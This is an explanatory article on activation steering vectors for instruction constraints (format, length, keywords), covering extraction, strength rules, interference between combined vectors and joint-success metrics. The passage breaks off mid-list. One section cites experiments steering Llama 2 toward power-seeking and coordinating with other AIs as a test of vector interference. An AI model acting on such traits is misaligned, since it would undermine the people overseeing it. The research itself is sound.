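# Combining instruction steering vectors to impose several constraints on a language model at once

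## What is an instruction steering vector?

An instruction steering vector is a direction in a large language model's activations (its internal numbers) that represents one instruction, such as "answer in lowercase" or "be brief". Researchers obtain it by comparing the model's activations on the same prompt with and without the instruction. Adding the vector to the activations while the model generates text pushes the output towards following the instruction, even when the prompt doesn't include it. This is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations during a run without changing its trained weights.

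Users often want one answer to meet several constraints, such as being in JSON, staying under a hundred words and leaving out a certain product name. Vectors of the same length can be added entry by entry, so one way to try to impose three constraints is to add three vectors in one run. However, researchers extract each vector separately, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that a vector keeps its effect when others are present. Only a few experiments are directly relevant to combined format, length and keyword constraints, and most of the wider evidence comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

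### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Each token enters the model as a vector and passes through a stack of layers. Most steering research now assumes the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each layer computes something from the token's current vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

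Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

The individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. If anything in the stream corresponds to an instruction, it is therefore more likely to be a direction than a single coordinate. They also note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. If a researcher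 adds a vector at layer 12, it passes to later layers just as layer 12's own output does, and those layers may use it, ignore it or erase it.

Instruction steering relies on the assumption that a model represents a given instruction as one direction. This assumption has worked well for traits such as sentiment and refusal, but there is evidence that models do not encode every feature this way.

### Extracting the vector

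Most early steering work aimed at broad traits like honesty, tone or sycophancy. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran et al., 2025) tests whether the same method works for verifiable constraints, which are instructions that a program can check the output against. The paper treats an instruction as a self-contained constraint that applies to one aspect of the output and could be added to many different requests.

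Their procedure starts from pairs of prompts. One prompt, x, is a bare request, such as a request for some facts about the footballer Lionel Messi. The other, x⁺, is the same request with an instruction added, such as to write the output as valid JSON. They run both prompts through the model and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, only at the last token of the input. In a chat model, this token is typically part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the recording captures the model's state just before the answer begins. Earlier studies had suggested that the state at this position affects the whole response, not only its first token.

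Subtracting one recording from the other removes much of what the two prompts share, Messi included. A single difference is still noisy, since a demand for JSON may disturb a question about football in ways in which it would not disturb a question about tax. So they repeat the subtraction over N pairs with different requests, take the average, and scale it to length 1:

v = (1/N) · Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

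u = v / ‖v‖

Here xᵢ and xᵢ⁺ are the recorded residual streams of the i-th pair, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The unit vector u keeps only the direction. To steer a new run, they multiply u by a number c, the steering strength, and add the product to the residual stream x′ of the new prompt:

x̃′ = x′ + c · u

They do this at a single layer, the injection layer. They do it at every token position because models tend to drift from an instruction as the answer gets longer.

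The best injection layer differs from one instruction to another, so Stolfo and colleagues test candidate layers on held-out prompts. For each layer, they measure how often the output satisfies the constraint. They also use GPT-2, a small older model, to compute the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Very low perplexity usually means that the text has begun to repeat itself, a symptom of oversteering. Oversteering occurs when the added vector pushes the activations so far that the text becomes repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. They discard every layer that produces such text. If none of the remaining layers improves on the unsteered model, they leave the instruction unsteered, which affects how their averages should be interpreted.

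Multiplying the vectors by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens get the highest logits, and these tokens are some evidence that the vectors contain roughly what they should. For the JSON vector, they include an opening bracket with a brace and the word "json". The lowercase vector gives "lower" and "lowest", but also "russ", for no obvious reason. The Urdu vector gives "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are English tokens about a religion and a region, not Urdu words. A vector can evidently pick up an instruction's associations along with the instruction itself, and the averaging step cannot separate the two.

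### Choosing the strength

A fixed value of c has an awkward property: it adds the same amount to a token whose residual stream already points in the desired direction as to one that does not. For format instructions Stolfo and colleagues avoid this with a formula that amounts to a target-projection rule. The product x′·u, the projection, measures how far the residual stream already extends along u. They first compute the average projection z̄ on prompts that do contain the instruction, then choose c to make up the difference:

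z̄ = (1/N) · Σᵢ xᵢ⁺ · u

c = z̄ − x′ · u

Because u has length 1, the projection after steering is x′·u + c, which equals z̄. If the average z̄ is 50, then c is 42 for a token with projection 8, 3 for a token with projection 47, and −5 for a token with projection 55, so steering lowers the last token's projection. Steering doesn't change the part of the residual stream perpendicular to u.

The target z̄ comes from the last input token of the training prompts, but the rule imposes it on every token of the new run. A written instruction seems to act less evenly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations on the same response with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Their example is sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, which is a personality trait rather than a verifiable constraint,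 but they report the same unevenness for other attributes and models. They grant that equalising the projection may help prevent oversteering, but object that it does not reproduce what a prompt does, and that the uneven pattern is probably part of why prompts work.

### Format, length and keywords

The recipe changes with the kind of constraint, and the differences matter once someone tries to combine vectors.

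| | Format | Length | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector stands for | one instruction, such as "all lowercase" | brevity in general | one particular word |
| Prompts behind it | drawn from about 450 examples per instruction | 50 base requests, with several phrasings of "be concise" | 20 base requests |
| Strength c | target-projection rule | set by hand | rule as a starting point, then a search over nearby values |

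Format instructions are the simplest case. Stolfo and colleagues made one vector for each of twelve format instructions, such as using JSON, writing in lowercase and avoiding commas, and one for each of nineteen languages. They count languages as format because changing the language changes how an answer is written but not its content.

A separate vector for every length limit would be impractical, since a user may ask for any number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Their main length vector comes from general requests for a brief answer, with no number specified. "At most two sentences" and "at most five" therefore get the same vector, and the user adjusts the length through c, with larger values giving shorter answers. In the main test of sentence limits, they wrote the limit into the prompt and added this vector with c = 20 for every limit from one to five. Compliance rose significantly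 for each limit, but the test only measures how the vector reinforces a written instruction. They also extracted vectors from requests for an exact length, such as precisely four sentences. The prompt again included the instruction, and the gain was significant for four of the five lengths.

Each keyword needs its own vector, which can be made on demand because 20 requests are enough and they need not relate to the word. Choosing the strength is harder. Asking for the word "striker" changes the model's activations little in an answer about football but a good deal in one about tax law, and the target-projection rule averages over both kinds of prompt. The average also includes prompts on which the model would have ignored the instruction. The resulting strength was sometimes too weak to affect the text, especially in Gemma 2 2B, which is why the extra search was needed.

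### Why "do not use this word" can promote the word

To ban specific words, Stolfo and colleagues first appended instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer" and extracted the vector as usual, planning to add it. But when they multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix, the banned word often had the highest logit. The vector for avoiding "books" gave its highest logits to "books" and "Books", and the one for avoiding "fish" gave them to "fish" and "marine". Adding such a vector makes the banned word more likely. This was not true of every word. The vector against "hypothesis" promoted "instead", and the one against "adult" promoted "youth" and "child", which are substitutes.

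The extraction method suggests why. A prompt that bans "fish" differs from the bare prompt by both mentioning fish and forbidding it, and the subtraction keeps both differences. Roughly, the exclusion vector is a sum m + p, where m represents the mention of the word and p represents the prohibition. If m is larger, adding the vector mostly makes the model more likely to write about fish. Recording activations at the last input token may make this worse. The answer has not begun at that point, and a banned word is seldom the first word of an answer, so whatever mechanism blocks the word may be barely active.

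Research on written prohibitions fits this account, although none of it concerns steering vectors. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how well a concept can be recovered from a model's activations. Recovery was best when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat worse when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far worse when the concept was absent. Telling a model to suppress a concept therefore leaves most of the signal produced by mentioning it. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that the forbidden concept becomes more accessible immediately after the negation. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplify the forbidden token.

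A more detailed study, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), suggests that this effect is limited. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and forbade that word. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model went on to use it, and in 13% of the cases where it did not. Mentioning the word can therefore backfire, but in most failures the ban lowered the probability, just not by enough. Rana traced the difference between success and failure to the last few layers. The study covers one model and a narrow task, and it does not show how strongly an averaged vector represents the mention of a word relative to its prohibition.

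Stolfo and colleagues fixed this by extracting the vector for including the word and subtracting it. Roughly, an inclusion vector is m + r, where r is the request to use the word. Subtracting it removes both parts, so neither works against the aim of avoiding the word. On validation prompts with Phi-3, this made more answers avoid the word than adding the exclusion vector did, and balanced avoidance better against text quality. In one example, the prompt asked for the steps of a procedure in the business software SAP and banned the word "step". The unsteered model wrote "steps" anyway, while the steered one wrote "comprehensive guide". When combining several constraints, one therefore subtracts the inclusion vector for a banned word.

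### IFEval and the single-vector baseline

Nearly all of these tests use IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions of 25 possible types. These include minimum and maximum word counts, a fixed number of bullet points, all capitals, no commas, required and forbidden keywords, and a set closing phrase. A short program checks whether a response complies, so the benchmark doesn't need a human or AI judge.

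The strict check tests the response as written, so it rejects some answers that a person would accept, such as one that ends with the required phrase but sets it in bold. The loose check therefore tests eight versions of the response and passes it if any of them passes. These are the original and the versions made by removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The loose check occasionally passes a response that it should reject, such as one that exceeds its word limit but falls under it once the first line is removed.

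Zhou and colleagues report two kinds of score, and the difference matters for work on combined constraints. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of single instructions that the model fulfils. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it fulfils every instruction. In late 2023, GPT-4 reached 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second under the strict check, and the smaller PaLM 2 S reached 55.8% and 43.1%. Joint success was lower even though the instructions were given as text, without steering vectors. The benchmark also makes combinations easier to satisfy, because its makers removed prompts whose instructions clashed, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still tests on it, alongside IFBench, a newer and harder set with 58 types of constraint.

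Stolfo and colleagues tested format instructions on the 163 IFEval prompts that contain them, using the loose check. In 2024, they ran the tests on the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, which were small models even at the time.

With no written instruction and no steering, about 10% of the responses complied by chance, for example because an answer happened to contain no commas. Adding the matching vector, still without a written instruction, raised compliance to about 30%, a statistically significant gain in all four models. With the instruction written in the prompt and no steering, compliance was between 60% and 90%. The vector alone thus produced perhaps a quarter to two fifths of the gain from a written instruction. Adding the vector to the written instruction reportedly helped noticeably in two models, but only the gain in Phi-3 was statistically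 significant. *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper, starts from the finding that steering often does worse than simple prompting.

The 30% figure is an average over instructions with very different results. For instructions about capitals and lowercase, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B complied more often with the vector alone than with the written instruction alone. The vector worked poorly for the instruction to end with a given phrase, because the phrase differs from prompt to prompt and a vector averaged over many phrases cannot specify one of them. For two more instructions, a title in angle brackets and an answer from a fixed list of options, steering improved compliance at hardly any layer in any model, and some vectors produced only strings of repeated brackets. Stolfo and colleagues left these two unsteered in nearly every setting, so the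 average includes prompts that received no vector.

The evidence for keyword steering is stronger for banned words than for required ones. Without a written instruction, subtracting the inclusion vector significantly reduced the use of banned words in both models tested, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B. When the ban was also written in the prompt, the improvement was significant only in Gemma. Steering also increased the use of required words, but none of these gains was statistically significant on the 86 test prompts.

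IFEval's automated checks, such as counting commas, don't measure the quality of an answer. Its check for sections confirms that the sections exist, but not that they contain anything. To measure quality as well, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request would include, and then mark the responses against them. Format steering without a written instruction lowered this score about as much as writing the instruction did, apart from a few answers that degenerated into repetition.

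These single-vector figures are the baseline for judging any combination, including the two-instruction runs that Stolfo and colleagues later tried with Phi-3. Interference means that one vector's effect changes because another is present. A format vector alone fails about seven times in ten, so if it fails equally often alongside a length vector, there is no interference. Because the lowercase and closing-phrase vectors have such different rates on their own, each combination has to be compared with the individual vector's rate rather than the 30% average.

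## What would it mean for several vectors to add up cleanly?

Saying that steering vectors add up can mean that the vectors themselves add inside the model, or that their effects on the text add. The vectors can always be added, because that is only arithmetic, but whether their effects add has to be tested. A lowercase vector and a brevity vector would add up cleanly in the second sense if using both gave lowercase text as often as the lowercase vector alone, and answers as short as the brevity vector alone.

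The simplest combination is the same-layer sum. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, write it as the original state plus each vector times its own strength. For two unit vectors u₁ and u₂, that is:

x̃′ = x′ + c₁ · u₁ + c₂ · u₂

The vectors can be added in any order, and subtracting c₂ · u₂ afterwards would leave exactly the state that adding c₁ · u₁ alone produces. Problems come from how researchers choose c₁ and c₂, and from what the rest of the model does with the sum.

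### Why the effects need not add

The layers after the injection layer are nonlinear, so their response to a sum of vectors can differ from the sum of their responses to each vector. Choosing each word is also nonlinear, so the vectors' effects on the text may not add even when their effects on the logits add exactly. Suppose a model is about to begin its answer with "The" because the logit for "The" exceeds the logit for "the" by 3, and two vectors each raise the logit for "the" by 2. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, neither vector changes the word alone, but together they do. If each vector instead raised the logit by 4, either would change the word alone, and adding the other would have no further effect on it.

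Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that effects add exactly if everything between the edited activation and the measured score is affine over the tested states. An affine function only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and adds a constant. Language models don't meet this condition, but a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so the effects of small changes to the activations could still nearly add.

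Their experiments fit that expectation. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that split an activation into many directions, only a few of which are active on any one text. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active directions, removed random subsets, and tried to predict the model's behaviour by adding up the directions' individual effects. The prediction was imperfect in all 57 settings, though often only slightly. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the individual effects left a median of about 2% of the variation unexplained. In eight of nine settings, the prediction improved when they removed only half of each direction's contribution.

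Adding individual effects worked less well for predicting the effect of combined steering directions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.59 when the prediction used only individual effects and 0.78 when it also included a term for each pair. The experiment used autoencoder directions rather than instruction steering vectors, and it measured numerical readouts rather than whether a whole answer passed or failed a check. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that the effects of strong instruction vectors add.

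### The cross-term

Two vectors can also disturb each other at the injection layer itself, before any later layer acts. After the same-layer sum, the state's projection on u₁ is:

x̃′ · u₁ = x′ · u₁ + c₁ + r · c₂

Here r is u₁ · u₂, which for unit vectors is their cosine similarity. The state therefore moves along u₁ by c₁ + r·c₂ and along u₂ by c₂ + r·c₁. The extra part, r·c₂ or r·c₁, is the cross-term. It is zero when the vectors are at a right angle. Otherwise it grows with the strength of the other vector, so a strong vector disturbs a weak one more than the reverse. With three or more vectors, the movement along each one includes a cross-term from every other, and these can add up or partly cancel.

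In an invented example, u₁ steers toward lowercase text and u₂ toward brevity, and a token's state has to move by 20 along u₁ and by 50 along u₂ to reach the two targets. The target-projection rule, applied to each vector separately, gives strengths of 20 and 50.

If r is −0.45, the net shift along the lowercase direction is 20 − 0.45 · 50 = −2.5, so the brevity vector has cancelled the lowercase vector and pushed the state slightly the wrong way. The shift along the brevity direction falls much less, from the required 50 to 41. If r is 0.46, the shift along the lowercase direction is 20 + 0.46 · 50 = 43, more than double the required 20, which could cause oversteering.

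Real vectors can overlap this much. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the two cosines in *ORBIT*, between vectors for conversational tones, not verifiable instructions. They also explain why scaling every vector to length 1 solves only part of the problem. Without scaling, the longest vector dominates the sum, and their vectors for personality traits differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer. Scaling makes the strengths comparable, but the right strength for each vector still depends on all the others. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reaches a compatible result through theory and a small simulation, in which the effect of changing one feature was less isolated when the features overlapped more.

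### When the order matters

Setting two projections in turn with the target-projection rule differs from adding two fixed vectors in that the order matters, and only the projection set last is guaranteed to end on target. In the earlier example with r = −0.45, applying the lowercase vector first moves the state by the required 20 along u₁, but also by −9 along u₂. The rule then gives the brevity vector a strength of 59 instead of 50 to make up the difference. This brings brevity exactly to its target but lowers the lowercase projection by about 26.6, for a net shift of −6.6. In the opposite order, lowercase ends exactly on target and brevity falls short.

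| Method, at r = −0.45 | Strengths (lowercase, brevity) | Lowercase shift (needs 20) | Brevity shift (needs 50) | Length of total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strengths from the original state | 20, 50 | −2.5 | 41 | 44.7 |
| Lowercase, then brevity | 20, 59 | −6.6 | 50 | 53.1 |
| Brevity, then lowercase | 42.5, 50 | 20 | 30.9 | 48.9 |
| Joint solution | 53.3, 74.0 | 20 | 50 | 69.0 |

In separate-layer injection, the depth of the layers fixes the order, since the model reaches the earlier layer first.

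Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, observed this order effect with personality traits. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs, two traits whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87. They measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the power score when they varied the strength of coordination. The sensitivity was 1.49 with power first and coordination second, 0.14 with the order reversed, and 2.17 with ordinary vector addition. Putting power second makes its score more stable, but it also puts coordination in the less favorable first position.

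*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) defines a comparable measure for verifiable constraints. Its method controls a model with trained input tokens, which are placed after the prompt in some order. Order variance is the largest difference in accuracy between any two orders of the same constraints, averaged over all combinations. Summing vectors at the same layer with fixed strengths always gives an order variance of zero, because addition doesn't depend on order, so a zero doesn't show that the sum works.

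### Solving for both strengths at once

The order effect disappears if one chooses both strengths together. Let a be the shift that the lowercase target requires and b the shift that the brevity target requires. The strengths then have to satisfy two equations:

c₁ + r · c₂ = a

r · c₁ + c₂ = b

As long as the vectors don't lie on the same line, there is exactly one solution:

c₁ = (a − r · b) / (1 − r²)

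c₂ = (b − r · a) / (1 − r²)

With a = 20, b = 50 and r = −0.45, the strengths are about 53 and 74, and both projections reach their targets. However, this disturbs the state more than the plain sum does. The length of the total push, √(c₁² + c₂² + 2r·c₁·c₂), rises from about 45 to about 69, because the two vectors partly cancel and each has to be strong enough to offset the other. The total push grows steeply as the vectors approach opposite directions. At r = −0.9, the strengths would be about 342 and 358 and the total push about 157, even though the required shifts are still 20 and 50. A push that large could oversteer the model while meeting both targets.

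At r = 0.46, the brevity vector alone would move the state by 23 along the lowercase direction, more than the required 20. The lowercase strength therefore comes out at about −3.8, which means subtracting a little of the lowercase vector to steer for lowercase. This makes sense only if the brevity vector's overlap with u₁ really produces lowercase text, which does not follow from the algebra.

Ogasawara and colleagues use a related joint method, one of several that remove overlap between vectors. They write the state in coordinates where each steering vector is its own axis, set those coordinates, and convert the result back. They prove that setting one coordinate leaves the others unchanged, so the order cannot matter. In their test with power and coordination, the sensitivity was 1.11 in either order, about half the value for ordinary addition. A good deal of dependence still remained after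 the geometry was corrected.

### What the angle leaves out

A vector's projection is a convenient measure of its presence, but later layers may respond along a different direction, and the cross-term that matters is the one along the direction they use. Suppose that, with r = −0.45, the later layers detect the lowercase instruction along a direction perpendicular to the brevity vector. This direction can still pick up 89% of the lowercase vector, since √(1 − 0.45²) is 0.89, and it picks up none of the brevity vector. The plain sum would then leave the lowercase signal intact, even though the projection on u₁ makes the signal look as if brevity has wiped it out. The joint solution would raise the lowercase strength from 20 to 53 unnecessarily.

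*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) builds on a framework in which two concepts are causally separable if changing one doesn't affect the other. In that framework, separable concepts have nearly perpendicular directions only under an appropriate inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Ordinary cosine similarity uses the standard inner product, which may not be the appropriate one.

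The right targets for combined instructions are also uncertain. Stolfo and colleagues compute each target projection from prompts that contain a single instruction. A prompt that asks for both lowercase and brevity might produce different projections, and then reaching both targets exactly would not reproduce the state that the written instructions create. Someone could check this by recording the projections on prompts with both instructions.

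Even an exact right angle removes the cross-term only at the layer where it is measured. If the next layer's response to the lowercase vector extends along the brevity direction, the two directions become linked there. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a right angle between two directions did not guarantee independence through the rest of the network. In experiments by Ogasawara and colleagues, trait vectors for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking still affected each other somewhat, despite a cosine similarity of only 0.028.

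### Normalisation inside the model

One source of interference affects even perpendicular vectors. Many models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. The stream keeps its full length, but the layer's calculations use the rescaled copy, so a vector's influence depends on its size relative to the whole state.

Suppose that the state has length 100 and is perpendicular to both vectors, which are also perpendicular to each other. Adding only the lowercase vector, with strength 20, makes the state's length √(100² + 20²), or about 102, and the lowercase part is 19.6% of that length. Adding a brevity vector with strength 50 as well raises the length to about 114 and lowers the lowercase part to 17.6%. If the brevity strength is 200 instead, the length is about 224 and the lowercase part is only 8.9%. The projection on u₁ is 20 in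 all three cases, so the target-projection rule would be met even though the next layer received a much weaker lowercase signal. The rest of the original state, including the information about the user's question, shrinks by the same factor as a share of the length.

Research on grammatical tense supports the idea that a steering vector's size relative to the model's activations matters, although tense is not a verifiable constraint of the kind in IFEval. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded to steering strengths of 5 to 25, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 100 to 250. The proposed explanation is that the Qwen model's activations are generally larger, so the steering vector must be larger to have the same relative size.

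In this example, a moderate second vector reduces the lowercase share by only about a tenth. Normalisation becomes a serious problem when one vector is very strong, or when several vectors together make the state much longer.

### Measuring interference

Geometry can't show whether the vectors' effects add, so researchers have to measure the model's output. The most direct measure is how much the score for a constraint changes when other vectors are added to the one for that constraint. If the lowercase vector produces lowercase text in 80% of answers alone but 60% with the brevity vector, the change is −20 points.

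Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use this comparison for pairs of personality traits. A language model rates how strongly an answer expresses each trait, from 0 to 100. They call a pair constructive if both ratings are at least 50 and neither is more than 20 points below its value under single steering. A pair is dominant if one rating is at least 50 while the other falls by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fall by more than 20. These labels overlap, because two traits that each fall from 90 to 60 fit both the dominant and the destructive definition. A trait that becomes much stronger when combined with its partner can still belong to a constructive pair, although that is interference too.

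The direct comparison doesn't account for the effect the other vector may have on the constraint by itself. Brevity, for example, makes it easier to avoid commas. Suppose that 10% of unsteered answers contain no commas, compared with 30% with a no-comma vector, 20% with a brevity vector and 40% with both. The brevity vector adds 10 points with or without the no-comma vector, and the no-comma vector adds 20 points with or without the brevity vector. Neither amplifies the other, although the direct comparison suggests amplification because the combination scores 10 points higher than the no-comma vector alone.

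An interaction term corrects for this. For one constraint's score s, it is:

I = s(both) − s(no-comma only) − s(brevity only) + s(neither)

Here the interaction term is 40 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 0. If the combined run had scored 30%, the direct comparison would have shown no change, but the interaction term would have been −10. Interference in the strict sense is a nonzero interaction term. The direct comparison gives the same answer only when the other vector alone doesn't change the constraint's score. Calculating the term requires scoring every constraint in four runs (with neither vector, with each vector separately, and with both).

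Ma and colleagues define the same quantity for pairs of autoencoder directions, given whichever other directions are present. Those other directions matter when combining three vectors, because adding a keyword vector may change the interaction between lowercase and brevity. The interaction term also depends on the scale used to measure it. If two vectors each raise a pass rate from 10% to 60%, perfect addition would predict 110%. Since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, the interaction term has to be negative regardless of what happens inside the model.

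Some measures only show whether a combination is useful. Ghasemi and colleagues report a geometric gain, which is positive only if every targeted attribute improves on the unsteered model, so one large improvement can't hide a failure elsewhere. But the comparison is with no steering, so a pair could have a positive gain even if each vector had lost half its usual effect.

### Joint success

Users who ask for several constraints want one answer that meets all of them. Joint success is the share of answers that do. If 80% of answers meet a lowercase constraint and 70% meet a brevity constraint, and the two are independent, joint success is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The average of the two rates is 0.75, even though 44% of answers fail at least one constraint.

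The joint success rate is at most 0.7, because every answer that meets both constraints also meets the brevity constraint. It is at least 0.5, because 20% of the answers fail one constraint and 30% fail the other, so no more than half can fail at least one. The two separate rates don't narrow the range further, so researchers have to check each answer for both constraints to find the exact rate.

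The product of the single success rates falls quickly when those rates are low. Format vectors alone averaged 30%. At that rate, two independent constraints would both be met 9% of the time, and three would all be met less than 3% of the time, even without interference. Written instructions show a similar decline. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that on coding tasks with three or more instructions, most leading models scored below 50% when all the instructions had to be met.

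However, independence is only a reference point. A very short answer has fewer chances to include a banned word, so brevity and word exclusion may succeed together more often than the product predicts. Some requests are also harder than others under any constraint, which has the same effect. Other constraints clash, and Radevski and colleagues give the example of answers in German with title case, since German has its own rule of capitalising every noun. A joint success rate above or below the product is therefore not enough to show that the vectors interact.

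It also helps to compare each constraint's success rate in the combined run with its rate when its vector is used alone. Suppose that lowercase falls from 80% to 60% when the brevity vector is added, brevity stays at 70%, and joint success is 42%. Since 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, the weaker lowercase effect explains the whole drop from the expected 56% (0.8 × 0.7). If instead the rates stay at 80% and 70% but joint success is 50%, each vector works as often as it does alone, and joint success is lower because no answer fails both constraints.

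Kang and colleagues combine their scores differently. They average each score for language, conciseness and relevance to the question over all the answers, then take the harmonic mean of these averages, a type of average that a low value pulls down. This penalises a setting in which one score is high and another is close to zero, but it can't show whether the successes occur in the same answers. The harmonic mean of 0.8 and 0.7 is about 0.75, almost the same as their ordinary average. If half of the answers were in German but too long, and the other half were short but in English, the pass rates for language and length would both be 0.5, as would their harmonic mean, even though no answer would meet both constraints. Their actual conciseness score measures how much shorter the answer is than the unsteered one, rather than pass or fail, so an answer of half the length scores 0.5.

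Radevski and colleagues measure true joint success, counting an answer only if it meets every requested constraint. They test each combination on 1,000 prompts. Sample size matters here because the differences of interest are small. For a measured joint success of 0.56, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.59 with 1,000 prompts. With 70 prompts, as Kang and colleagues use per condition, it would run from about 0.44 to 0.68, which covers most of the range of joint success possible when the individual success rates are 0.8 and 0.7.

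## Can format, length and keyword vectors work at the same time?

Two tests of steering with verifiable constraints produced conflicting results. Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 for two instructions at once and found that both scores improved. Radevski and colleagues added vectors together in Qwen3-8B, and fewer than 2% of the answers met both constraints. These results are only partly comparable because the tests differ in almost every choice about steering, including what counts as success.

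### Two vectors at once in Phi-3

Stolfo and colleagues tested two pairs of constraints. The first combined a format vector with the general brevity vector, across 13 kinds of format instruction (the twelve described earlier, plus language). The second combined the lowercase vector with a ban on a particular word, which they imposed by subtracting that word's inclusion vector. They tested both pairs with and without the instructions written in the prompt.

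They injected each vector at a separate layer because earlier work by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots had found that merging several vectors into one mostly failed. Each vector went in at the layer where it had worked best alone, which was layer 12 for brevity and layer 28 for the banned word. On bare requests, the lowercase vector went in at layer 18, after the brevity vector in the first pair and before the banned-word vector in the second.

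This arrangement probably protects format vectors better than the brevity vector. If the brevity vector has already pushed the state away from the lowercase target, the target-projection rule compensates at the later layer. The brevity vector's strength is set by hand, so nothing adjusts it when a later vector counteracts it.

Accuracy rose on both instructions in both pairs. Stolfo and colleagues plot the scores but give no figures in the text, where they claim only that accuracy increased. They tested each pair with and without written instructions, and they mark only one of the four results as statistically significant, which is lowercase with a banned word when the prompt had no written instructions.

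That pair was also a favourable choice, because both vectors had worked well alone in Phi-3 and the two constraints hardly compete. A model can usually write in lowercase and still find a synonym. The result shows that two vectors that each work well can both be useful in one run, but it provides little evidence about weaker or less compatible vectors.

### What a rise in both scores leaves open

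Stolfo and colleagues score each instruction separately and do not report how often one answer met both constraints.

The experiment also doesn't measure interference, because it only compares using both vectors with using neither. Without testing each vector alone on the same prompts, we can't tell whether either one lost part of its effect in combination, or whether brevity alone raised the format score.

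Another problem is that the format average may include requests steered without a format vector. On bare requests, the researchers had found no useful layer in Phi-3 for six of the nineteen languages and five of the twelve other formats: JSON, multiple sections, a bracketed title, a fixed list of answers and a set closing phrase. The combined test reused the layers chosen earlier, so it had none for these instructions. If the researchers kept the same settings, as their description implies, they applied only the brevity vector to a request for JSON and brevity.

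Prompts like these can't show how two vectors interact, and including them moves the average change in format compliance towards the effect of brevity alone. With the instructions in the prompt, only two of the twelve non-language formats were left unsteered, but fourteen of the nineteen languages were too, mostly because Phi-3 already answered in the requested language.

The decision to leave out a vector was based on little data. Stolfo and colleagues used 96 validation prompts for the format instructions, eight per instruction, so a single answer could change an instruction's score by 12.5 percentage points. Some of the omitted vectors may have had a modest effect that was too small to detect with eight prompts.

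When the prompt contained the written instruction, the best layer for the no-commas vector in Phi-3 was layer 12, the same as for brevity. Under the settings described, this would have been the only combination in the experiment with both vectors applied at the same layer. Its result would have been especially informative, but it can't be separated from the average over all formats.

They also give no quality scores for the combined runs, although single vectors had already damaged some answers. With the capitals vector, Phi-3 wrote a numbered list about a film villain that kept alternating between two sentences about her redemption. In another steered answer, it listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen colonies. Such failures were uncommon with one vector, but two vectors disturb the model's state more, and a format check can pass an answer that is mostly repetition.

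The researchers tested a narrow range of combinations. They did not combine a required word with any other constraint. That would have been a harder test than a banned word, because their keyword-inclusion vectors had produced no statistically significant gain alone and a brief answer leaves less room for an extra word, especially one unrelated to the question. They also did not steer for format, length and a keyword together, combine two format instructions, or repeat the experiment on a second model. They did not test conflicting instructions, which they expected to cause problems.

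### Summed vectors in Qwen3-8B

In a study published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Radevski and colleagues call earlier evidence on combined steering anecdotal, including the Phi-3 test. Their own evaluation is much larger and measures joint success. It mainly tests their own method, which uses learned steering tokens in the prompt, and includes summed activation vectors as one of the baselines.

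The constraints come from four groups:

- Language: Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese or German
- Length: 10–50, 50–70, 70–90 or 90–120 words
- Casing: lowercase, uppercase or title case
- Structure: one, two, three, four or five sentences

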